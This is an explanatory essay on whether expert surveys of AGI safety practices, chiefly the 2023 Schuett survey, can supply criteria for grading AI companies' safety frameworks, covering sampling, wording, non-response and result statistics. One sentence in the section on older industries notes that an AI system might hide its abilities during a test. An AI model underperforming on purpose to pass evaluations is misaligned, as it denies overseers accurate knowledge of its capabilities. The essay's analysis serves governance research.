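# Expert surveys on AGI safety practices as a source of criteria for grading AI safety frameworks

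## Safety frameworks, grading criteria and why graders ask experts

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy for keeping severe risks from its most capable AI systems at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. Researchers and campaigners outside the companies now grade these policies. They need criteria for what a good framework should contain, and one source they have used is surveys of experts on which safety practices AI companies should adopt. How reliable the surveys are as a source of criteria depends on which experts took part, how the questions were worded, and how much expert agreement can prove about practices that hardly anyone has tested.

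### What a framework contains

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, divide a typical framework into four parts: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. The risks are mostly catastrophic, which they roughly define as causing at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of a safety framework.

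In risk identification, a company works out how its systems could contribute to a catastrophe. It writes threat models, which describe the steps that could lead to harm, and sets the capability levels at which it would have to act. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. A model at its High threshold would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at its Critical threshold could create a new route.

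Risk assessment involves gathering evidence about what a particular model can do, mainly through tests, and setting rules for interpreting the results. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards that the company will apply at each level. Companies often write these as if-then commitments to add a safeguard, or stop, if a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development. Risk governance concerns the company itself, including who approves decisions and who checks that staff follow the policy. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal advisory group reviews and approves the threat models. METR, which helped to popularise these frameworks, compares all twelve and gives the wording of these rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

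On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

The twelve frameworks are more alike in outline than in substance. METR found that all of them include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Only nine companies set capability thresholds, and only eight state conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

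### Why outsiders grade these documents

No universal standard defines acceptable risk, so each developer writes its own policy, sets its own limit and decides whether a model has exceeded it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model, and no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks.

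Outside grading is a partial substitute. Alaga and colleagues expect it to expose gaps that companies can then close, and they hope public grades will push companies that care about their reputation to outdo one another. They also meant the grades for the public, most of whom lack the expertise to notice when a company oversells its policy, and for regulators, who may one day have to judge frameworks and should start practising.

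In California, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to supply a framework that meets specified criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is still legally unclear what would violate a company's own framework under the California law. Vague commitments are hard to break, so outsiders have a reason to read them closely.

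Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its own, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some revision is healthy, since companies learn as they go. But the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that ranks AI companies twice a year, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Stelling and colleagues found similar cases and note that, without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

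### What a grader measures against

A grading criterion is a question on which graders score a framework. One of the seven criteria in the rubric by Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is external scrutiny, meaning whether third parties scrutinise the framework. Graders give a mark from A to F on each criterion, guided by more specific questions called indicators, such as whether third parties audit how the company implements its framework.

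Every grading criterion implies a claim about what a good framework includes, so a company marked down for having no outside audit may fairly ask why a good framework would provide for one. Mistral, a French developer that lets users download and modify its models, raised this sort of objection when the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in July 2026. It told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Mistral had ignored repeated requests to answer a questionnaire. That may explain some missing information, but it does not settle whether the same criteria should apply to a company that gives its models away.

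The choice of criteria can also reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues, who scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers much else that companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Graders need a description of a good framework, or as Stelling and colleagues put it, "an ideal to measure against". The most readily available source is what companies already do. A practice that one company has adopted is at least feasible, which answers the complaint that critics ask for the impossible. But a grader who only compares companies with each other has no reason to mark them down for an omission they all share. For example, none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

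Nuclear power, aviation and banking have rules that have been in use for decades. Campos and colleagues (2025) adapted such rules to AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, and Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on the result. The older industries improved their rules by learning from accidents, but AI developers may not get the same chance because some harms could be irreversible. An AI system might also hide its abilities during a test. The adaptation is still unfinished, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists unsolved questions for each stage of risk management.

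Governments have also issued guidance. Before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed practices for AI companies, and researchers quickly checked company statements against 42 of them. Official guidance has an authority that a research group lacks, but its writers must still get their list of practices from somewhere, and they may leave the hardest question open. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to describe how it defines its capability thresholds but lets the developer decide how high to set them.

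The best source of grading criteria would be tests of whether a practice, such as an outside audit, makes a catastrophe less likely, but there are too few of them. Many tests measure what a model can do, which doesn't answer that question. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence on real-world effectiveness to be limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

Alaga and colleagues include expert opinion among their indicators but rank it below empirical evidence, because experts may be biased and even a consensus among them is only weak evidence that a framework works. Its advantage is that experts can hold considered views about practices that no company has tried.

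### Why the surveys began in 2023

That advantage mattered a lot in the spring of 2023, because the other sources contained very little. No company had published a safety framework, the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and the UK guidance was some months away. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a risk management framework for AI in general, but others were still adapting it for developers of the most general systems.

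When Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), they knew of no independent effort to create best practices for organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They called these organisations AGI labs, and included Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all attacked their own models to find weaknesses, but as far as was publicly known, no lab had a chief risk officer, a board committee for risk or an internal audit team. Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AGI labs, academia and civil society how much they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do.

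They placed the survey within a simple model of how a practice becomes law:

1. Each company tries out its own ways of keeping its work safe.
2. Some of these come to be recognised as best practices.
3. Standard-setting bodies, such as NIST or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), draw on those practices when they write standards.
4. Legislators turn the standards into law.

The survey's main purpose was to support step 2 by finding out which practices already had broad support. Schuett and colleagues add that the steps often run in parallel, as they did for safety frameworks. Companies began experimenting with frameworks in 2023, and by August 2024 METR was comparing them. By December 2025, lawmakers had reached step 4 while researchers were still arguing over which frameworks were good. METR's comparison that month printed passages of SB 53 and the EU Code beside the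 company rules they resembled.

The model leaves out how a practice comes to count as "best". Other companies might copy it, evidence might build up that it works, or experts might endorse it. A survey can contribute only the endorsement.

### How the surveys measure agreement

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered on a five-point scale or chose "I don't know". The researchers scored the scale as strongly disagree (−2), somewhat disagree (−1), neither agree nor disagree (0), somewhat agree (1) and strongly agree (2). The agreement share is the percentage of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree with a statement. Mean agreement is the average score, leaving out "I don't know".

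Suppose ten people rate a statement. Five strongly agree, three somewhat agree, one neither agrees nor disagrees, and one somewhat disagrees. The agreement share is 80%, and mean agreement is (5 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 0 − 1) / 10 = 1.2. If two more people answer "I don't know", the agreement share falls to 8 out of 12, or 67%, but the mean stays at 1.2 because it excludes their answers. A practice can therefore have a fairly high mean even if many respondents do not understand it. The mean can also hide disagreement. It is 1.0 if everyone somewhat agrees, but also if three-quarters strongly agree and a quarter strongly disagree.

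The 51 experts were a purposive sample, meaning the researchers picked them for their expertise rather than at random. For example, researchers might invite people who wrote well-known papers on AI risk, whereas a random sample would be drawn by lot from a list of all AI researchers. The share of a purposive sample that agrees with a statement describes the people who answered and is not an estimate of what the whole field thinks.

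### The practices that experts name most often

Four practices recur in the surveys and in the arguments over grading. Their definitions come largely from the 2023 survey's statements and from the 2024 survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. In the 2024 survey, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk to society.

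A **pre-deployment risk assessment** is a company's effort to identify, analyse and evaluate the risks of a powerful model before releasing it. Uuk and colleagues add that it should cover reasonably foreseeable misuse and inform the decision whether to release the model.

A **dangerous capability evaluation** tests whether a model can do something hazardous, such as manipulate people or help someone cause harm. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test it for persuasion, long-range planning and awareness of its own situation. Uuk and colleagues treat these evaluations as one component of a pre-deployment risk assessment. An expert who endorses the assessment has therefore largely endorsed the evaluations too, so high agreement on both is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

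In **red teaming**, people or automated systems play the attacker and try to make a model fail or cause harm. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt its attacks to the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low, especially if it had little access or time. Respondents in 2023 rated a statement about external red teams, so a company that uses only its own staff does not fully meet it.

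A **third-party model audit** is an examination of a model by an independent outside body, usually before release. The auditor, which could be a government, judges the model's safety or supplies evidence for a judgement. Uuk and colleagues specify that auditors should have suitable technical access, for example a way to train the model further for testing. In a governance audit, the auditor examines the company's own structures and procedures. The implementation audit in the GovAI rubric is a governance audit, and experts who support third-party model audits do not necessarily support governance audits.

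## How the 2023 survey chose its experts and wrote its statements

AGI safety has no professional register, so Schuett and colleagues had to decide who counted as an expert. They also wrote 50 statements about practices, many of which no company had yet tried. A grader who cites the survey relies on both sets of choices.

### The 92 people on the list

The seven researchers, all at GovAI, first chose sectors: AGI labs, academia, civil society (non-profits and think tanks), and a remaining group of government, consulting firms and other tech companies. They then chose organisations within each sector and people within each organisation. Finally, they added individual experts from outside those organisations, which brought the list to 92 people.

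The survey team judged expertise by the number and quality of a person's relevant publications and by their role at a relevant organisation. They also considered who was likely to be available and willing. A grader would like to know whether someone is good at judging safety practices, and these criteria can fail to show that. Someone with a dozen papers on making AI systems pursue the right goals may never have dealt with an internal audit team, but was still asked whether AGI labs should have one. A bank's head of internal audit would know how such teams fail, but would probably have no publications on AGI and so little chance of an invitation.

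Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and that they probably missed some leading experts and favoured people they already knew. They suggest that later surveys add safety engineers, scholars of organisations, people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and people who are younger or less well known.

They consider the small sample less of a worry than it would be elsewhere, because the field was small and the 92 experts included many of its leading figures. That is a reasonable defence for statements about dangerous capability evaluations, which few people outside the field had studied in 2023. It is weaker for statements about board risk committees, chief risk officers and audits, because many people outside AI had worked with those for years and were not on the list.

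### Thirteen days of emails and one workshop

The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. The researchers sent an invitation and a reminder, then wrote again in the last three days, partly in case spam filters had caught the earlier messages. They received 51 replies, a response rate of 55.4%, which was high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers.

The median respondent took 11 minutes. Someone who rated all 50 statements in that time spent about 13 seconds reading and rating each one. That is enough time to judge whether a practice sounds right, but hardly enough to think through what it would cost or how a company might get around it.

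On 5 May, three days before the survey closed, the researchers held a one-hour online workshop for the same 92 people. The 21 who came discussed how the field could create best practices for AGI labs, and the researchers reminded them to fill in the survey. Some respondents may have answered only after this discussion, which was led by the people who wrote the questions. Schuett and colleagues do not report how many replies came in after the workshop, so readers cannot check whether it affected the answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again, so researchers can see who changed their mind after seeing the group's views.

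The researchers collected names in a separate questionnaire from the ratings and promised not to publish anyone's sector, gender or written comments. This protection matters to lab employees who think their company should do more. But the data and code the researchers put online leave out the sector labels, so outsiders cannot recheck the comparison between lab staff and everyone else.

### Who replied

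Of the 51 respondents, 25 (49%) said they worked at an AGI lab. Schuett and colleagues report this as 43.9% because they divide by the 57 answers given, as respondents could name more than one sector. Thirteen respondents named academia, seven a non-profit and six a think tank, while three preferred not to say. Nobody named government, although the researchers had included it among their sectors.

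Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named, including Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Toby Ord of Oxford, and Jason Matheny of the RAND research institute. They gave their names after answering and did not see the paper before it came out, so being listed does not mean they endorse its conclusions.

Of the 33 named respondents, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. If 25 respondents worked at labs, Google DeepMind supplied at least 44% of them, so a good part of any agreement among "the labs" in the survey may come from one company. In that case, about 13 of the 18 unnamed respondents were probably lab staff too, but the public does not know which labs they worked at.

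The lab staff in the sample are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues, because the researchers looked for people with a record in safety and governance. A safety researcher may want outside audits, but an executive would have to postpone a launch to allow for one. A grader can use the survey to learn what safety-minded people inside the labs consider good practice, but it is a poor guide to what the companies would accept.

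Lab staff agreed with the statements more, on average, than academics or people from civil society did. One might have expected a large lab contingent to lower agreement instead, because employees may go easy on their employers.

### What the 41 missing answers could change

Of the 92 people invited, 41 did not reply. If their views were very different from those of the people who did, the results would misrepresent even the group the researchers chose to invite.

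Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed with the statement on third-party model audits, for example. If all 41 non-respondents had disagreed, 50 of the 92 people on the list (54%) would have agreed, which is still a majority. Agreement would stay above 80% even if non-respondents were much more sceptical than respondents, as long as at least 24 of the 41 (59%) agreed, for a total of 74 out of 92.

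Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who replied may differ from those who did not. For example, someone who thinks talk of AGI is silly might well ignore a survey about it. But busy people don't answer surveys for many reasons, so it is unlikely that all 41 non-respondents opposed audits.

But the calculation covers only the 92 people invited. The researchers never approached the head of internal audit at the bank, and her opinion can't be inferred from assumptions about the 41 who did not respond. For the most popular statements, the choice of whom to invite creates more doubt than the response rate.

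### Where the statements came from

Schuett and colleagues drew their 50 statements from four sources. Some statements described what individual labs already did, such as pre-deployment risk assessments and dangerous capability evaluations. Some described labs' plans, such as the third-party model audits that OpenAI had said it would commission. Others, including third-party governance audits and incident reporting, came from proposals in the literature, and the rest came from discussions with experts and colleagues. The researchers give these examples but do not trace each statement to its source or state a rule for deciding which practices to leave out.

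Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional, and 36 to 39 people rated each optional one. Several of the optional statements cover company governance and public disclosure, which are much of what a grader looks for in a safety framework. They include statements on board risk committees, chief risk officers, third-party governance audits, and publishing the results of internal risk assessments and external scrutiny.

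Fewer people answered these statements, so non-response could affect the results more. On third-party governance audits, 32 of 37 people agreed, or 86%, which looks only a little weaker than the 98% for model audits. But 55 of the 92 invitees gave no answer. If they had all disagreed, agreement would be 35%. To keep it above 80%, 42 of those 55, or 76%, would have to agree. Strong support for governance audits among the 92 therefore depends on the people who didn't answer thinking much like those who did. They may well do so, but a grader needs to assume much less to conclude that the 92 strongly support model audits.

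### What respondents had to fill in for themselves

Before the first statement, respondents read definitions of AGI, AGI labs and safety and governance practices. Schuett and colleagues admit that their definition of AGI is vague, and they left many terms in the statements undefined. Three of the most popular statements were that AGI labs should "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", "establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment" and "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected".

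Respondents were given no definition of a "powerful" model. One person may have pictured GPT-4, which had come out a few weeks earlier, and another a system that could do most human jobs. Both would tick "strongly agree", but the first would be asking for an audit of products already on sale and the second for an audit at some point in the future. "Appropriate" is vaguer still, because a respondent could agree that a company should have appropriate safety restrictions whatever restrictions they had in mind, including very light ones. Similarly, the "significant fraction" of staff who should work on safety could mean one employee in twenty or one in two.

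The statements also did not specify when the practices should be in place. Schuett and colleagues note that some respondents may have read them as being about the present or the next year or two, others about three to five years ahead, and others about the approach to AGI. Even respondents who had three to five years in mind, which means May 2026 to May 2028, would by now expect the practices to be in place or being introduced.

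A few statements combined two questions. For example, respondents rated whether labs should report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors and other AGI labs". Anyone who wanted reports to go to the government but not to competitors had no good way to say so.

The verbs matter as well. A lab that commissions an audit, receives a damning report and releases the model the next day has done what the statement on audits requires. The same goes for external red teams. To see what respondents were not asked, compare the audit statement with an invented version that has a date, a threshold and a cost:

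> From 1 January 2024, AGI labs should give an independent auditor six weeks with any model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and should not release it until the auditor approves, even if a competitor launches a similar model first.

Operations are the calculations a computer performs during training, and their number is a common rough measure of a model's scale. Someone who strongly agreed with the original statement could reject this version because they doubt that enough competent auditors would exist by January, think that an outside firm should advise a company but have no veto, or object to losing six weeks to a less careful rival. Others would reject it as too weak, because a smaller model can be dangerous too or because six weeks is not enough. A grader would need to know how many people hold each view to decide whether a particular company's audit is good enough, and the 98%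 agreement with the original doesn't show this.

The most loosely worded statement concerned access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers without receiving a copy. Nearly all the statements said that labs should do something, but this one said only that they should "strongly consider" deploying powerful models exclusively through an API. A company could consider this, publish the model for anyone to download, and still comply. Schuett and colleagues regret the wording and suspect that agreement would have been lower without it. A separate statement, which opposes open release unless the lab can demonstrate that it is safe enough, gives graders better support for marking a company down for releasing its models openly.

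More detail did not always help, and Schuett and colleagues think the example standards named in two statements were too specific. They suspect that many respondents had never heard of them. Thirteen of 51 people answered "I don't know" to the statement about enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks through a single system, and seven gave that answer to the one about information security standards. These answers may reflect the merits of the practice less than the backgrounds of the people on the list, few of whom came from corporate risk management.

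### Practices that respondents found missing

At the end of the survey, respondents could add practices it had left out. They suggested 50 more, some of which nearly repeat others. For example, two entries propose that labs build realistic models of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

More than one respondent suggested an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, which is a lab's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. Several wanted companies set up so that they could put benefits to society ahead of profit. Individual respondents suggested protecting whistleblowers, publicly predicting how often harmful incidents would happen, capping the size of models, and limiting harm to AI systems that might be sentient.

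One respondent to the 2023 survey proposed that labs set "red lines" for their work in advance, but none of the 50 statements asked about that. The closest was the statement on pausing when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which did not require anyone to decide beforehand what "sufficiently" meant. Capability thresholds fixed in advance have since become a central part of most safety frameworks. The survey therefore offers no direct support for a criterion on whether a company sets clear thresholds, though many graders would rank that criterion near the top.

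Schuett and colleagues concluded from the write-in answers that their 50 practices were not sufficient for good governance, so a company can't defend itself by pointing out that a practice was not in the survey. But nobody rated the write-in suggestions, so one respondent's support for whistleblower protection is not evidence of wide support.

### What two outside reviewers thought

In May 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions and publishes reviews of research, released two anonymous reviews of the survey paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), who managed the reviews, report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both reviewers rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy. The second review involved a minor conflict of interest.

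Unjournal reviewers rate a paper by estimating its rank among all the serious research in its area that they have read in the past three years. In *Unjournal data update*, a preliminary analysis of 95 reviews, Reinstein (2025) measured how closely pairs of reviewers agreed on overall quality, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.52 across all papers, and 0.22 for the four on catastrophic risk, long-term issues and forecasting. Two favourable ratings are a good sign, but a third reviewer could easily have disagreed. The reviewers' objections are therefore more useful than their ratings to someone who wants to use the survey in grading.

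The first objection is that the sample may over-represent safety-minded respondents. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists this as a key limitation, and the reviewer supported it by noting that over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. The survey researchers' own account of how they picked people is better evidence, since working at a lab does not make a person safety-minded and some critics would assume the opposite. In that account, the researchers conceded the bias but defended it as a strength, because they wanted to learn what specialists in AGI safety recommend. This defence is only partly useful to a grader. Specialists are the right people to ask which practices address the risks they study, but people who have built careers on AI risk are likely to favour a practice when asked whether it is worth a six-week delay.

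In *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025) report the second reviewer's concern that the survey was circular, because Schuett and colleagues took statements from what labs already do and lab staff then agreed with them. They also pass on a suggestion that the researchers should have used an explicit rule for including or excluding practices. Schuett and colleagues had disclosed their sources and admitted that the list was incomplete, but they had not addressed the concern about circularity.

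The objection has some force. Of the five practices with the highest average ratings, at least three were already in use at one or more labs, and OpenAI had announced plans for a fourth. But if lab staff were simply approving of their own work, people outside the labs should have given noticeably lower ratings. On third-party model audits, the average ratings were almost identical, 1.80 from lab staff and 1.82 from everyone else. The circularity probably affected the list of practices more than it affected the ratings. A questionnaire built partly from what companies do or plan to do gives experts fewer chances to endorse ideas that companies dislike, such as a cap on model size.

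Schuett and colleagues disagree most with their reviewers about the third objection. The first reviewer argued that the statements capture agreement in principle and spare respondents the trade-offs of real governance, and asked whether they would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. Schuett and colleagues had already suspected that abstract wording raised agreement, but they still called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argue that researchers should first find out which general practices have broad support, and that specialists should then settle the details, which no single survey could do.

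This makes sense if experts still support a practice once its details are specified. The survey offers a little evidence that they do. The statement on internal audit was unusually precise, requiring a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, and 86% of respondents still agreed with it. But none of the statements mentioned a practice's drawbacks for labs, which the researchers knew were a concern. At their workshop, participants said that labs might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did too, and that cooperation between labs could break antitrust law. They also pointed out that a company's own records of known risks could become evidence in a lawsuit. The paper reports these concerns only as notes from a discussion, so we can't tell how many of the 51 respondents would have changed their ratings because of them.

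The second reviewer added that agreement with a practice could mean many different things. One respondent may think that bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, would prevent disasters, while another may think they are cheap and do no harm. Schuett and colleagues accept that they cannot tell these apart because they did not ask respondents for their reasons. Their closing claim to have shown what labs should do "to reduce risk, according to leading experts" has a similar problem, because the survey asked what labs should do but not how much risk that would remove. The 2024 survey did ask its experts about risk reduction.

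The last objection is that the paper claims too much. Its policy section concludes that AGI labs need to improve their risk management, especially the way they govern risk. One reviewer could not see how that followed from the results, and it doesn't follow from the survey alone. Respondents said that labs should have bodies such as a board risk committee. To conclude that labs need to improve, the researchers also had to show that they lacked such bodies, and they relied on public information to do so.

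They interpreted missing public information inconsistently, though. They found no public statement from Anthropic about monitoring how people use its deployed models, but wrote that they strongly suspected it was doing so anyway. When they found no sign of risk committees or internal auditors, they called it a noticeable gap. Either guess may have been right. Graders who work only from published documents face the same choice whenever a company's framework doesn't mention a practice, and they can't use the survey's ratings to decide which guess to make.

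## What the 2023 survey found

In the spring 2023 survey, a majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements and strongly agreed with 28 of them. In *New Survey* (2023), a summary on GovAI's website, Schuett and colleagues report that an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. The average of the 50 mean responses was 1.39, on a scale where 1 is "somewhat agree" and 2 is "strongly agree".

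The 51 respondents gave 2,285 answers. The counts in the appendix of *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) add up to 1,284 answers of "strongly agree" (56%), 677 of "somewhat agree" (30%), and 123 that were neutral (5%). Another 103 answers (4.5%) disagreed, 43 of them strongly, and 98 were "I don't know".

The loose wording and the choice of respondents probably raised all of these figures, so a grader can learn more from the differences between statements than from the overall level.

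### The most and least popular statements

Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed with each of seven statements. The researchers usually quote the five with the highest means and leave out the two on monitoring released systems and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it. The table lists all seven, followed by the five statements with the lowest means. Neutral answers make up the rest of each row.

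| Statement (AGI labs should…) | Answers | Agree | Disagree | I don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Evaluate dangerous capabilities | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.88 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Set appropriate safety restrictions | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Commission external red teams | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.76 |
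| Monitor deployed systems and their uses | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.75 |
| Review research internally before publication | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.69 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.90 |
| Notify affected parties before deployment | 36 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 0.89 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models | 39 | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 0.72 |
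| Avoid jumps in capability | 37 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 38 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 |

Four of the five least popular statements call for labs to tell outsiders about a model, or show it to them, before release. Respondents had no general objection to that. Auditors and external red teams also see a model before release, and 96% of respondents wanted labs to report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. One possible explanation is that labs choose their own auditors and red teams but not their governments or competitors, though the survey did not ask for reasons.

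Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, but few respondents opposed it. Of the 38 who answered, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, 11 were neutral and 6 did not know. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought the practice unworkable rather than undesirable. They add that it may be more workable than people expect, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day. That is weak evidence, since companies can pick the same date by chance or because one is reacting to the other.

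The statement that labs should not deploy models "much more capable than any existing models" had the highest share of disagreement among the 50 statements. Labs compete to make such releases, yet only 6 of the 37 people who answered disagreed.

Support also fell as the statements became more specific. While 98% agreed that labs should set "appropriate safety restrictions", the shares were lower for particular ways of limiting a release:

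- 92% supported staged deployment, in which a lab starts with a few users and adds more as it gains confidence in the model's safety.
- 87% supported know-your-customer checks, which establish who is asking to use a powerful model.
- 84% supported keeping powerful models closed unless the lab can demonstrate that open release is safe enough.
- 76% supported the already softened statement on offering powerful models only through an API.

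Schuett and colleagues think these statements were too general, because the right way to release a model depends on circumstances. A grader marking companies on a particular release method should cite that method's figure, not the 98%.

Respondents also supported the statements on company governance, but less than those on testing models. The share who agreed was 86% for an internal audit team, 86% for third-party governance audits, 81% for a board risk committee and 79% for a chief risk officer. Mean scores for these statements ranged from 1.29 to 1.39, compared with 1.76 to 1.90 for risk assessments, capability evaluations, model audits and red teams. About one in ten respondents answered "I don't know" on the risk committee and the risk officer.

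Two of the statements that everyone had to answer drew seven objections each (14%). One was the statement against unsafe open release. The other was that labs should treat a significant update to a released model much like a new model and repeat the risk assessment. Labs update their models often, so following this statement would create a lot of work, which may be why some of the seven objected to it.

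About 89% of respondents agreed that labs should publish at least a summary of what outside scrutiny found, and 86% agreed for internal risk assessments, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous information. The statement on risk assessments also called for labs to justify accepting the risks that remain, which is close to what a grader looks for in a safety framework. However, only 37 and 38 people answered these two questions.

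### Why the agreement share and the mean rank statements differently

Staged deployment had an agreement share of 92% (47 of 51) and a mean of 1.33. The statement on complying with information security standards had a lower agreement share, 78% (40 of 51), but a higher mean, 1.48. A grader would therefore rank staged deployment well ahead of security standards by agreement share, but behind them by mean.

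Part of the reason is that only the mean reflects how strongly people agreed or disagreed. Of the 40 people who agreed on security standards, 31 agreed strongly, compared with 25 of the 47 who agreed on staged deployment.

The other part is the "I don't know" answers, which lower the agreement share but not the mean. Seven people answered "I don't know" on security standards and nobody did on staged deployment. Without those seven, the agreement share for security standards would be 40 of 44, or 91%, and the gap between the two statements would almost disappear.

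The choice between agreement share and mean score matters if a grader wants a cut-off. A rubric limited to practices with an agreement share of at least 80% would include staged deployment but not security standards. A rubric that instead required a mean of at least 1.4 would include security standards but not staged deployment. Neither rule is wrong, but a group that picks its rule after seeing the results can choose the one that produces the rubric it already wanted.

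Some statements have the same share of agreement but very different means. For example, 47 people agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and 38 of them agreed strongly, for a mean of 1.61. Another statement also had 47 people in favour but a much lower mean. Reporting both as "92% agreed" would hide how much more firmly the experts supported pausing.

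The statement on enterprise risk management had the most "I don't know" answers, at 25.5% (13 of 51). Only 57% of respondents agreed with it, the lowest share among the 30 statements that everyone had to answer. Of the 38 respondents who did not answer "I don't know", 29 (76%) agreed and 3 disagreed. The statement's unfamiliar examples, NIST's framework and the general risk standard ISO 31000, contributed to the uncertainty, but Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents also did not know the concept itself. They regret not having described it more accessibly.

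Unfamiliarity with enterprise risk management explains the 57% result better than the form of the statement does, because the statement on security standards had much the same form and did far better. Eight of the 13 respondents who answered "I don't know" worked at labs, which would have to adopt the practice. Graders shouldn't read the 57% as a judgment for or against enterprise risk management. A better survey would explain the practice in a sentence before asking about it again.

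Twenty-two percent of respondents answered "I don't know" about notifying "parties who will be negatively affected" by a model. They may have found it hard to picture who those parties would be, since a lab releasing a general-purpose model rarely knows in advance whom it will harm. The wording is plain, so jargon doesn't explain their answers.

### How precise a figure of 98% is

The survey had 51 respondents, so each person accounts for about two percentage points. The statement on using the best available safety and alignment techniques had 96% agreement, and one changed answer would have put it among the seven statements at 98%. The difference between 96% and 98% is therefore too small to base anything important on.

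A confidence interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. If researchers drew many random samples from a large population and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The simplest formula takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 50 out of 51 it gives a range from 94% to 102%, which is impossible. Wilson's method behaves better near 0% and 100%:

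(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (50/51), n is the number of respondents (51), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.947 ± 0.050, or about 90% to 99.7%. Most of the interval lies below the observed 98% because the true share has much more room to be lower than higher.

The same method gives an interval of 72% to 94% for third-party governance audits, where 32 of 37 respondents agreed. This interval is wider because fewer people answered and the share who agreed was further from 100%. A grader can say that a large majority of respondents supported governance audits, but can't tell from these answers whether support in a wider population is 75% or 90%.

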